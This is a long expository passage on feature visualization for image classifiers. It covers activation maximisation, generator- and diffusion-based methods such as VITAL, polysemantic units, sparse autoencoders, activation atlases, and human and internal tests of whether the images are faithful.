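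Many of the results look almost like photographs, because the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. This restriction can also make the search miss the input that activates a unit most. Suppose the unit is $\max(0,\ 3x_1+4x_2)$ from the previous section, and the generator was trained on data in which $x_2$ is always zero, so it can produce only inputs of the form $(c, 0)$. With the norm limited to 1, the search returns $(1, 0)$, with an activation of 3. The true maximum is 5, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the search result doesn't show that $x_2$ has the larger weight.

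Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested whether their own images reflected the network or the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. They used the same generator for all three networks. Its images for the ordinary classes looked normal, while those for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail.

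This is good evidence that the generator did not supply the overall layout, colours and sharpness by itself. But the evidence covers only large, visible properties, and all three networks shared CaffeNet's architecture. Image quality fell when the researchers applied the same generator to GoogLeNet and ResNet. They had also picked the search settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

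Researchers generated videos for a network that classifies human activities, and the frames did not follow smoothly from one another. The generator could have been at fault, but when they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's decision barely changed, so the network was ignoring the order of events.

The generated images had little variety. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting points kept leading to a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this with a step that has three parts:

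$$\text{change in }x=\epsilon_1\,\nabla\log p(x)+\epsilon_2\,\nabla\log p(c\mid x)+\text{noise}$$

$\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image, $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural images, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the network's probability for class $c$. The first term moves the image towards a generic photograph, the second moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise adds variety. The paper's best version applies this rule to the code instead of the pixels and learns the first term from data.

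The ratio of $\epsilon_1$ to $\epsilon_2$ sets the balance between making the images look natural and showing the network's own contribution. With $\epsilon_1=0$ and no noise, the rule is the plain search that produces static. A large $\epsilon_1$ made the images generic and no longer specific to the class, while a small value made them much more varied. For a hidden unit that others had labelled a face detector, the small value produced human faces, dog faces and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

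### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers of the network are distributed like those of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references are 50 random training images of the class when the target is a class, and 50 patches of training images that strongly activate the unit when the target is an inner unit.

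Consider one channel whose map has four positions. Suppose two reference images give it the values (0, 5, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1). VITAL sorts each list, giving (0, 0, 1, 5) and (0, 0, 1, 3), and averages them to (0, 0, 1, 4). If the image under construction gives (6, 8, 5, 7), its lowest two values get a target of 0, the next a target of 1 and the highest a target of 4. The mean squared difference is

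$$\frac{(5-0)^2+(6-0)^2+(7-1)^2+(8-4)^2}{4}=28.25$$

The search takes gradient steps on the pixels to lower this number, summed over channels and layers, with light penalties on total variation and pixel magnitude. Activation maximisation would favour an image that excites the channel everywhere, which is why repeated eyes or feathers can fill a picture. VITAL instead favours one strong response and three weak ones, as in real photographs.

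Sorting discards position, so the loss contains no information about where in the image the strong response belongs. This may be why VITAL has trouble with complex scenes. Görgün and colleagues list an ambulance, a vacuum cleaner and a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure among the failures.

Matching activations can also copy features that don't affect the unit. A unit that detects animal ears may have grass in most of its reference patches, and other channels will respond to the grass. For inner units, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back through the network from the unit's output and assigns each earlier activation a share of that output. A grass channel with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0 then counts as 0.

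Görgün and colleagues tested the images for all 1,000 classes in two ways. They checked whether the network under study assigned each image to the intended class, and whether CLIP, which compares pictures with captions, picked the right class name. These are the results for ResNet50:

| Images | Network assigns the intended class | CLIP picks the right name |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
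| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which also uses activation statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

They also ran a three-part study with 58 people. Participants first rated, from 1 to 5, how well images matched a given class name. They then rated how well images for inner units matched real patches that strongly excite those units. Finally, they described images in their own words without seeing the class name, and the researchers used a text model to score how closely each description matched it. VITAL did best in all three parts. On the descriptions, its median score was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

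### Why recognisable images may not be faithful

The CLIP results and the study show that people and other networks can recognise what VITAL's images depict. They are much weaker evidence that the images accurately show what the network has learned, because VITAL is guided by real images of the class, and an image made to match 50 photographs of pineapples should look something like a pineapple.

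In Görgün and colleagues' corruption test, adding 20 images from other classes to the references lowered CLIP's success rate from 66.6% to 47.3%. The network had not changed, and it still assigned 99.9% of the generated images to the intended class. The CLIP score therefore depends heavily on the reference images, which are not part of the network. The 99.9% is weak evidence too, since networks also classify static with near-total confidence.

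CLIP recognised 68.2% of the images VITAL generated from ViT-L-16, a vision transformer, but only 64.8% of the real photographs. An explanation cannot be more faithful to a class than real members of the class are, so this score must partly measure how typical an image looks. The second part of the user study has a similar weakness, because participants compared the images with the same kind of patches that had guided VITAL. The free descriptions avoid that problem but still measure only whether participants could recognise what the images showed.

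Suppose a network identifies huskies by the snow around them. The reference photographs contain both dogs and snow, and earlier layers respond to both, so VITAL will probably draw both. The viewer then cannot tell which one the network relies on, just as with dataset examples. Relevance weighting could separate the dog from the snow, but the class images in the table were made without it. When Görgün and colleagues applied it to the class "agaric", a mushroom, the image kept little more than the cap and its colouring. They acknowledge that, for classes, there is a trade-off between making an image easy to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning.

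VITAL has better evidence for inner units. On 90 units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared activations for the generated images with those for the 50 real images that excite each unit most. The generated image produced a higher activation than the real one about 56% of the time with VITAL and 26% with MACO. VITAL's images therefore excite their units about as strongly as the best real ones do, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the image is responsible.

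MACO's low scores in this comparison are puzzling, because Fel and colleagues had tested MACO images for a ResNet on six other classifiers, which recognised between 82% and 97% of them. Differences in the version of the network, the image size and the classifier used to test recognition could all contribute. In Görgün and colleagues' tests, people found larger MACO images more readable, but CLIP recognised only 1.6% of them. VITAL's advantage in recognisability is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

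### Diffusion models

Newer methods get their natural images from diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompt words that make Stable Diffusion generate images that activate the chosen unit. The result can be read both as a prompt and as a set of pictures. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

Their comparison with simpler prompts shows how much the generator supplies by itself. They made 100 images for each of 30 classes and measured how well the images activated the intended class. For 15 classes whose important features belong to the object, a prompt with just the class name scored 86.4 and DEXTER's optimised prompt scored 87.9, so the search added very little. For 15 classes where the network relies on incidental features, the class name scored 43.1 and DEXTER's prompt scored 63.0. DEXTER is most informative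 for classes like these, because a faithful picture differs from what the name suggests. In the class "dog sled", for instance, none of the five most important features includes a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues also started some searches from misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search still found features of the right class. This rules out the starting prompt as a source of bias, but the search cannot find images that no prompt can describe.

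Szokalski and Modrzejewski work on the compressed representation from which Stable Diffusion generates its images. They start with an image that the model generated while they artificially strengthened the feature of interest. This starting image also constrains the result, which may keep some of its content.

A method from May 2026 avoids prompts altogether. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising $a(x)-\lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x)-\lambda R(x)}$. Every penalty is therefore a hidden assumption about which images are likely. They replace it with an explicit one, the diffusion model's distribution $p(x)$, and draw typical samples instead of looking for a single peak:

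$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}$$

Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 1, 9.9% give 3 and 0.1% give 5, while static gives 10 but has a probability of one in a trillion. A plain search for the highest activation returns the static. With $\beta=2$, about 10% of the samples have an activation of 1, 58% have 3 and 32% have 5, and static almost never appears. With $\beta=4$, static makes up 32% of the samples. So somebody still has to choose $\beta$, which sets how much weight the activation gets relative to the constraint.

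Their program estimates the finished image at each stage of noise removal, runs the network on that estimate, and uses the gradient of the activation to adjust the next stage. They tested it on 100 sparse features of DINOv3, a recent image network. They first tuned all the methods to reach similar activations, which made the comparison fairer because no method could produce better-looking images by exciting the feature less. Four human raters scored how clearly the images for a feature shared a meaning. Their program's images averaged 2.9 out of 4, compared with 1.9 for MACO and 2.0 for DiffExplainer, an earlier method that searches over prompts. Their program needs more time and memory than ordinary activation maximisation.

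Another of their experiments shows why similar activations are not enough. They made the search also favour images that CLIP matched with a fixed caption, and gradually strengthened this preference. The feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18 in all four images they show, but the content changed greatly. Very different images can activate a feature about equally, and here the caption determined which one the viewer saw. A preference for natural photographs can have the same effect, and Zhou and colleagues concede that theirs may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

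## Reading the images and moving from single units to the whole network

An image that strongly excites a unit may contain things the unit does not need. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in layer mixed4a of Inception V1. A single search produced an image with two eyes and some downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. The researchers then searched for several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to the texture of fur. The unit's dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

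### Making several images for one unit

To make the images differ, the search maximises the unit's activation plus a diversity term. For each image, the program takes every pair of channels in a layer, multiplies their activations at each position and adds up the products. The sums form a table, called a Gram matrix, that shows which channels respond together but not where. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the tables for each pair of images, which is 1 if the tables have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. The diversity term is minus the sum of these similarities.

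Suppose a layer has one channel for eyes and one for fur, each with two positions. An image with eye activations (2, 0) and fur activations (1, 1) has the table 4, 2, 2, 2. An image with no eyes and fur activations (2, 2) has the table 0, 0, 0, 8. Their similarity is 0.38, compared with 1 for two copies of the first image. Moving the eyes in one of those copies to the other position would leave its table unchanged, so the similarity would still be 1.

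If the unit responds only to fur, the search can remove the eyes from one image without lowering the activation. If the unit depends on eyes, removing them lowers the activation, so the search will keep them unless the diversity term has too much weight. Checking that all the images still excite the unit strongly helps to detect that problem.

The term can also add things unrelated to the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that eyes sometimes appear for this reason. The images can also differ from one another in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the search produced several types of ball but did not cleanly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls.

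Another remedy is to start the search from different images. Random starts may all lead to the same pattern, as they mostly did for Erhan and colleagues, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, took their starting images from real photographs:

1. Collect photographs that excite the unit. For a class, they used all of its roughly 1,300 training images. For a unit inside the network, they used the 1,000 that excited it most out of 50,000.
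2. Record each photograph's activations in one layer and reduce them to a point on a plane, keeping similar photographs close together.
3. Group the points into clusters, ten for each class.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start one search from each average.

For the class "grocery store", this produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. The network classified some of the fruit images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store". In the first two layers, the facets did not differ noticeably. From the third layer onwards they differed more and more, at first in rotation and colour and eventually in content. For example, one facet showed a close-up of an ostrich's face and another showed a distant pair of ostriches.

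This method always returns as many facets as the researcher asks for, even if the unit has fewer. Some of the visible content of the starting images may also remain after the search. A facet missing from the photographs has no cluster, although the diversity term could still reveal it.

### Units that mix unrelated things

Some units respond to things that seem unrelated. *Feature Visualization* describes unit 55 in the layer mixed4e as responding to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe the same unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature that excites the unit, but the images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have nothing obvious in common.

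Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. The distinction between a polysemantic unit and one with several facets depends partly on human vocabulary. Fruit and shopfronts look no more alike than cats and cars, but a unit that responds to both can be described as having several facets because the term "grocery store" covers them.

Mixed units make it much harder to work out how a network computes its answers. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Their suggested cause is superposition, in which a network spreads each pattern over several units so that it can represent more patterns than it has units. An invented layer with two units, $P$ and $Q$, shows how this can work:

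| Content of the picture | $P$ | $Q$ | $P-Q$ | $P+Q-4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Leaves | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Car and leaves | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both units are mixed, since $P$ responds to cats and cars and $Q$ to cats and leaves. But $P-Q$ is positive only for a car alone, and $P+Q-4$ picks out cats. In the last row, however, a car among leaves produces the same activations as a cat, so this arrangement works well only if cars and leaves rarely appear together.

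Larger layers have room for many more directions. *Probing the Probes* notes that a space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

### From units to directions

If combinations of units represent concepts, we need to visualise directions in activation space. *Feature Visualization* gives a simple example in which adding a unit for "black and white" to a unit for "mosaic" produced an image of a black-and-white mosaic. The researchers also visualised random directions and found that many were interpretable, though less often than single units. Single units are therefore a better choice than random directions, but they are not the only meaningful directions. In 2017 the researchers had almost no idea how to choose useful ones.

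Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to choose. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them to rewrite a layer's activations $x$ as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises both the error in this approximation and the total of the $f_i$. In the invented layer, the activations (4, 4) could be a car feature at 4 plus a leaf feature at 4, for a total of 8. They could also be a single cat feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) at 5.66. The penalty favours the cat. That is usually right if cats are common and cars among leaves are rare, but the penalty cannot tell which was in a particular picture.

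Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers of Inception V1, with two to eight times as many features as units. One unit that earlier researchers could not categorise split into features for brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrasts and more complex stripes. Another unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into one feature for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error in the autoencoder's output. When she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties, the third feature weakened and the other two grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also means that how a unit splits depends on a setting the researcher chooses. She presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test.

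Szokalski and Modrzejewski extended the comparison to Stable Diffusion in 2026. The channels whose images were a jumble of animal parts and noise came from a layer with a sparse autoencoder, and many of the autoencoder's features gave much clearer images, including roses, cables and human figures. The images for one feature showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. Its dataset examples shared a composition along that diagonal but no object or texture, and the composition would have been hard to notice without the synthesised images.

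The searches started from pictures made by strengthening the same feature, but those pictures had no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal probably did not come from the starting point. Some doubt remains because another feature also produced diagonal strokes while the researchers were tuning the method. They also judged the images by eye and looked at only one layer. A stronger test would compare the feature's responses to pictures with the same content but different compositions.

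*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets a stricter standard for calling a direction a concept. Strengthening or suppressing the direction should change the network's behaviour related to that concept. *SALVE* did this for a network with ten classes. Activation maximisation on one feature produced a ball dimpled like a golf ball. In a separate test, *SALVE* reduced the network's final weights in proportion to a church feature's contribution to each activation. Accuracy on churches fell almost to zero, with little effect on the other classes.

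Researchers can also look for a direction for a concept they already have in mind by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations. *Probing the Probes* visualised such a direction for "car", and the images included road and vegetation. To find out how much a probe relies on such surroundings, the researchers collected car-free pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as containing cars. They then trained a second probe to separate these from other car-free pictures.

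Across 148 concepts, these second probes recognised the original concept with 74% accuracy without being trained on any examples of it, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of the "car" direction that the two probes shared, the road and vegetation became much fainter, so the visualisation had correctly revealed a problem that the probe's accuracy did not show.

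Dataset examples need careful reading for directions as well as for single units. People often interpret a feature by looking at the part of each picture where it is most active. In vision transformers, every part of a picture can influence every other part, and Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the most active part often differs from the parts that cause the activation. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose.

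### Activation atlases

An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of activations that actually occur in a layer. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made one for Inception V1 as follows:

1. Run a million photographs through the network and record the activations of all the channels at one random position in each. This gives a million lists of numbers, each of which describes one patch of a photograph.
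2. Lay the lists out on a plane with a program that places similar ones close together.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average, by searching for an input whose activations point in the same direction.
5. Estimate which classes each cell supports, by multiplying its activations by the gradient of each class's logit.

The fourth step needs a small change to the objective. Suppose the target is $(1, 1)$, the cat direction in the invented layer. The usual objective adds $P$ and $Q$, so an extreme car with activations (20, 0) scores 20, while a cat with activations (8, 8) scores 16. Carter and colleagues multiply this sum by the cosine similarity between the activations and the target direction, which lowers the car's score to 14.1 and leaves the cat's at 16.

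The atlas for a middle layer has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, ground, water, text, people and fruit. These regions often merge gradually into one another. Comparing layers shows how the network combines patterns. Sand and water are separate in a middle layer, and both support the class "sandbar". In the last layer before the logits, a single cell contains both.

Carter and colleagues also used atlases to compare pairs of similar classes. One pattern that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" was round, shiny and metallic, and it also strongly supported "steam locomotive". They concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. A pattern that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" also supported "baseball", apparently because red stitching on a white ball resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

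To test this, the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". With a larger baseball, it changed to "baseball". They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs of the relevant class, using patches of random noise to control for the effect of covering part of the picture. The chosen patches produced the intended wrong class in about two photographs out of five, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Patches designed by an optimisation program work much more reliably, but the chosen patches came from people's understanding of the atlas, so their success is good evidence that this understanding was partly right. Some comparisons yielded no such patches, and the researchers tested only one network.

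An atlas depends on the photographs used to make it and on choices such as grid size. Averaging can create misleading cells. If cars at (4, 0) and leaves at (0, 4) fell into the same cell, their average would be (2, 2), which points in the cat direction. The layout program makes this less likely by keeping different activations apart, but Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid can hide important features.

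### Findings confirmed by other methods

Curve detectors are probably the most thoroughly checked units in Inception V1. The synthesised images for these units showed curves, each unit with its own orientation. Olah and colleagues list six further kinds of evidence:

- Dataset examples contain curves in the expected orientation.
- Artificial drawings of curves excite the units, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite them strongly.
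- When a picture rotates, one unit's response fades as the next unit's grows.
- The weights leading into the units form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand to detect curves behave much like the learned ones.

Together, this evidence makes it hard to doubt that the units detect curves, though Olah and colleagues accept that something rare could also activate them. No unit detected curves at certain orientations. Gorton tested her autoencoder's features with the same kind of artificial curves and found features that covered several of these missing orientations.

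Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs, comics and drawings of Spider-Man and spiders, and to the written word "spider". A unit for people in Inception V1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text. Goh and colleagues identified the CLIP units using synthesised images, dataset examples and pictures of English words. In a sample of 50 units from one layer, they judged 76% interpretable and 18% mixed but with interpretable facets.

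They examined a unit for Donald Trump more closely by collecting about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and labelling them by hand. Of the pictures with activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump.

From the response to text, the researchers also predicted that written words should be able to override the rest of a picture in determining the network's answer. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% probability. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports another case involving a unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

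### What a complete gallery leaves out

Even an image for every unit would not explain how the units work together. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco unit, and the information did not divide neatly into units for ideas such as "California" and "city". Most people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own either. The Trump unit, for example, helps to represent Mike Pence. Atlases show combinations that occur in the data, but they do not show which parts make up each one. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still lists understanding the network on a larger scale as future work.

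A gallery also doesn't show how much each unit matters to the output. *SALVE* describes a feature that responds to towers in pictures of both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, probably because churches have other recognisable features, such as stained glass. The image of a tower would be the same in both cases, so to measure a feature's importance, one has to change the feature and see how the network's answers change.

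Finally, the images show what activates a unit most, while most ordinary activations are moderate. The Trump unit responds moderately to his associates, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. push it below zero, but an image made to maximise the unit need not show either. Goh and colleagues also found that some units respond to different things at medium and strong activations. Methods for separating mixed units can have the same problem. *DUNE* (2026) starts from the parts of pictures that activate a unit most and relies on all the unit's concepts appearing among them, so it could miss a concept that activates the unit only moderately. Including more parts makes this less likely. To cover more than the highest activations, Gorton divided the range from zero to each feature's highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew random examples from each.

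## Testing whether the images predict what the network does

People who have understood a unit from its image should be able to predict how it will respond to new pictures. Their success rate tests the image regardless of how clear or natural it looks. Researchers have also compared how a network processes synthesised and real images internally, and have tried the method on networks for which they already knew the right answer.

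### Predicting which picture excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of channels in Inception V1. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that excite one channel most and nine that excite it least, then guessed which of two new photographs excites the channel more. The reference images were either synthesised with the method from *Feature Visualization* or real photographs.

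Ten people took part in the main experiment. Borowski and colleagues included dataset examples, which are real photographs, only as a baseline for the synthesised images. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with dataset examples, and were close to the chance level of 50% with no reference images. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in 64% of trials with synthesised images and 84% with dataset examples. They were also more confident with dataset examples and, when they were right, answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

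Scores were only slightly higher for channels that researchers had picked out as easy to interpret, so the result does not seem to come from an unlucky choice of channels. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, because in a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with such networks did no better than the others. When participants saw only one reference image, the number shown in many publications, they were right 65% of the time if it was synthesised and 73% if it was real.

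Both new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. A score of 82% therefore shows that people can usually tell what excites a channel most from what excites it least. It doesn't show whether they could predict more moderate activations.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this as part of a much larger study of 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. For two of the networks, they replaced the extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones. The photograph in each pair that activated the unit more still did so more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy fell close to chance for participants who saw synthesised images. It also fell sharply for those who saw dataset examples, but stayed above chance.

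This may be the most damaging result for anyone who wants to use the images to understand ordinary behaviour. A defender of the images could reply that the less extreme photographs showed a different facet of the unit, which the reference images would not be expected to include. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, and took this as evidence that all the photographs reflected the same kind of behaviour. But a unit with several facets could also produce a smooth range of activations if the ranges for different facets overlapped. Even if the defender is right, a user who sees only the top images would make the wrong predictions.

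In the original, easier version of the test, dataset examples were more helpful than synthesised images for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than Inception V1, although many of them classify photographs more accurately. Synthesised images were significantly more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but still far less helpful than dataset examples. The improvement is consistent with the clearer images that Engstrom and colleagues had obtained from adversarially trained networks.

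Better synthesis methods may narrow the gap. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test on output units of three networks, in which 174 participants saw images from MACO, images from the older Fourier method or no images. The kind of image had a significant effect on how often they chose correctly. However, output units are a relatively easy case because each one stands for a class that people can often name.

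### How much of the score comes from elimination

Participants can sometimes choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the images that excite the unit least all show maize, and one of the two new photographs also shows maize. The other photograph is then probably the right answer.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured this effect by replacing the reference images that most excite a unit with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs reveal little or nothing about what excites the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

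Relative to the new baselines, ViT-B/32 looks slightly easier to understand than ResNet-50, scoring about 26 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The raw scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had reported, 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, suggested the opposite.

Elimination probably does not explain why dataset examples beat synthesised images. With a single reference image and no weakly exciting images, Borowski and colleagues still found 73% accuracy for dataset examples and 65% for synthesised images.

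### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

The main argument for synthesised images is that they can separate the cause of an activation, such as a tennis ball, from things that appear with it, such as a dog. People who have seen a synthesised image of only the ball should then predict that covering the ball in a photograph will lower the activation more than covering the dog.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on Inception V1:

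1. Take a photograph that strongly excites a unit.
2. Slide a square patch, 90 pixels wide, over the photograph and record the activation at each position.
3. Make one copy with the patch where it leaves the activation lowest and another with the patch where it leaves the activation highest.
4. Ask a participant which copy excites the unit more.

Each of five groups of 50 people saw a different type of reference image, or none. Participants answered correctly about 67% of the time with synthesised images, between 66% and 67% with various kinds of real photograph or a mixture, and 60% with no reference images. The synthesised images helped a little, but showed no advantage over real photographs in the task that should have suited them best.

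Two simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden scores about 63%, and so does choosing the copy whose patch covers the area with less contrast. Carelessness does not seem to explain the participants' low scores, since two of the researchers took the same test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher.

The test could miss a real advantage, because even a person who understood the unit well could easily choose wrongly. A large square often covers several things at once, and in some trials the two patches had similar effects on the activation. Participants tended to do better when the effects differed more. Görgün and colleagues later used this kind of question in a user study of VITAL.

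### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues also designed two tests that do not offer a choice between pictures, so participants have less room to answer by elimination. Participants either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. After quality checks, 377 participants remained.

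To score a click, the researchers first make a map of how much each part of the photograph contributes to the feature's activation. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value on this map is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the map's average value. For a click on an above-average pixel, the score is

$$s=0.5+0.5\,\frac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu}$$

A click on an average pixel scores 0.5, the chance level, and a click on the highest pixel scores 1. A click on a pixel with $p=0.9$ scores 0.9 if the feature is active over a broad area and $p_\mu=0.5$. The same click scores only 0.75 if the feature is concentrated in a small area and $p_\mu=0.8$, because a pixel then has to rank higher to be clearly part of the active area.

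On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B/16, a network trained on labelled photographs. The four newer, general-purpose networks did worse than ViT-B/16 on both tests. Participants saw a MACO image, nine dataset examples and a heatmap for each example, so these scores measure how useful the whole set is, not how much the MACO image added.

The participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5, although its features were the hardest to locate and participants' descriptions of the same feature agreed least. A user who feels sure what a set of images means should still test that interpretation on new pictures.

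Among the six networks, those whose features had activity concentrated in smaller areas tended to have features that were easier to understand (the rank correlation with the click score was 0.91). Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among single units in 2023 and found no reliable relationship. Both results can be true, because a pattern across networks need not hold across units. But six networks are too few to be sure that concentration makes features easier to understand.

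### Comparing activations inside the network

Tests with people measure both the images and people's ability to interpret them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a check that does not involve human judgement. If a synthesised image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

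The check compares the activations of two images in one layer by their rank correlation. This replaces each activation with its place in the order from lowest to highest, and measures how well the two orders agree. If no two activations in a list are equal, the formula is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of activations and $d$ is the difference between an activation's ranks in the two lists. The result is 1 if the orders are the same, $-1$ if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an invented layer with four activations:

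| Image | Activations | Ranks | Correlation with the first cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photograph | 9, 6, 3, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Second cat photograph | 8, 3, 5, 0 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 2, 5, 7, 0 | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.2 |
| Synthesised cat image | 20, 12, 30, 4 | 3, 2, 4, 1 | 0.4 |

The synthesised image has much higher activations than the photographs, but this does not affect the correlation, which depends only on their order.

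A correlation of 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself, because even two photographs of cats do not match perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues rescale it so that 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is that between photographs of the same class. In the example, 0.4 becomes $(0.4-0.2)/(0.8-0.2)=0.33$.

They applied the check to Inception V1, with ten synthesised images for each of ten randomly chosen classes. The rescaled similarity stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. So in most layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

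Low similarity in the earliest layers would not matter much. These layers respond to edges and colours, and a synthesised image can differ from photographs in both and still show the right object. Low similarity in the middle layers is more of a problem because, according to *Feature Visualization*, they respond to textures and parts of objects. If the image showed the parts that the network uses to recognise cats, some similarity should have appeared there.

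Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail the check, using two further collections of photographs, one of which contained only classes the network had never learned. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the synthesised images were to ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the synthesised images may be much further from the training data than either collection.

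The layout of the images could also lower the similarity. The check compares activations position by position (there are 802,816 activations in the largest layer), so an image with the right parts in unusual places might score badly, and synthesised images often repeat an eye or a patch of fur across the whole picture. The test covered one network, one method and only output units, so it is strong evidence about those images but weaker evidence about activation maximisation in general.

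An image could pass the check without being faithful. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic image of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit responds only to the grass. VITAL's images have the same weakness and would probably pass too.
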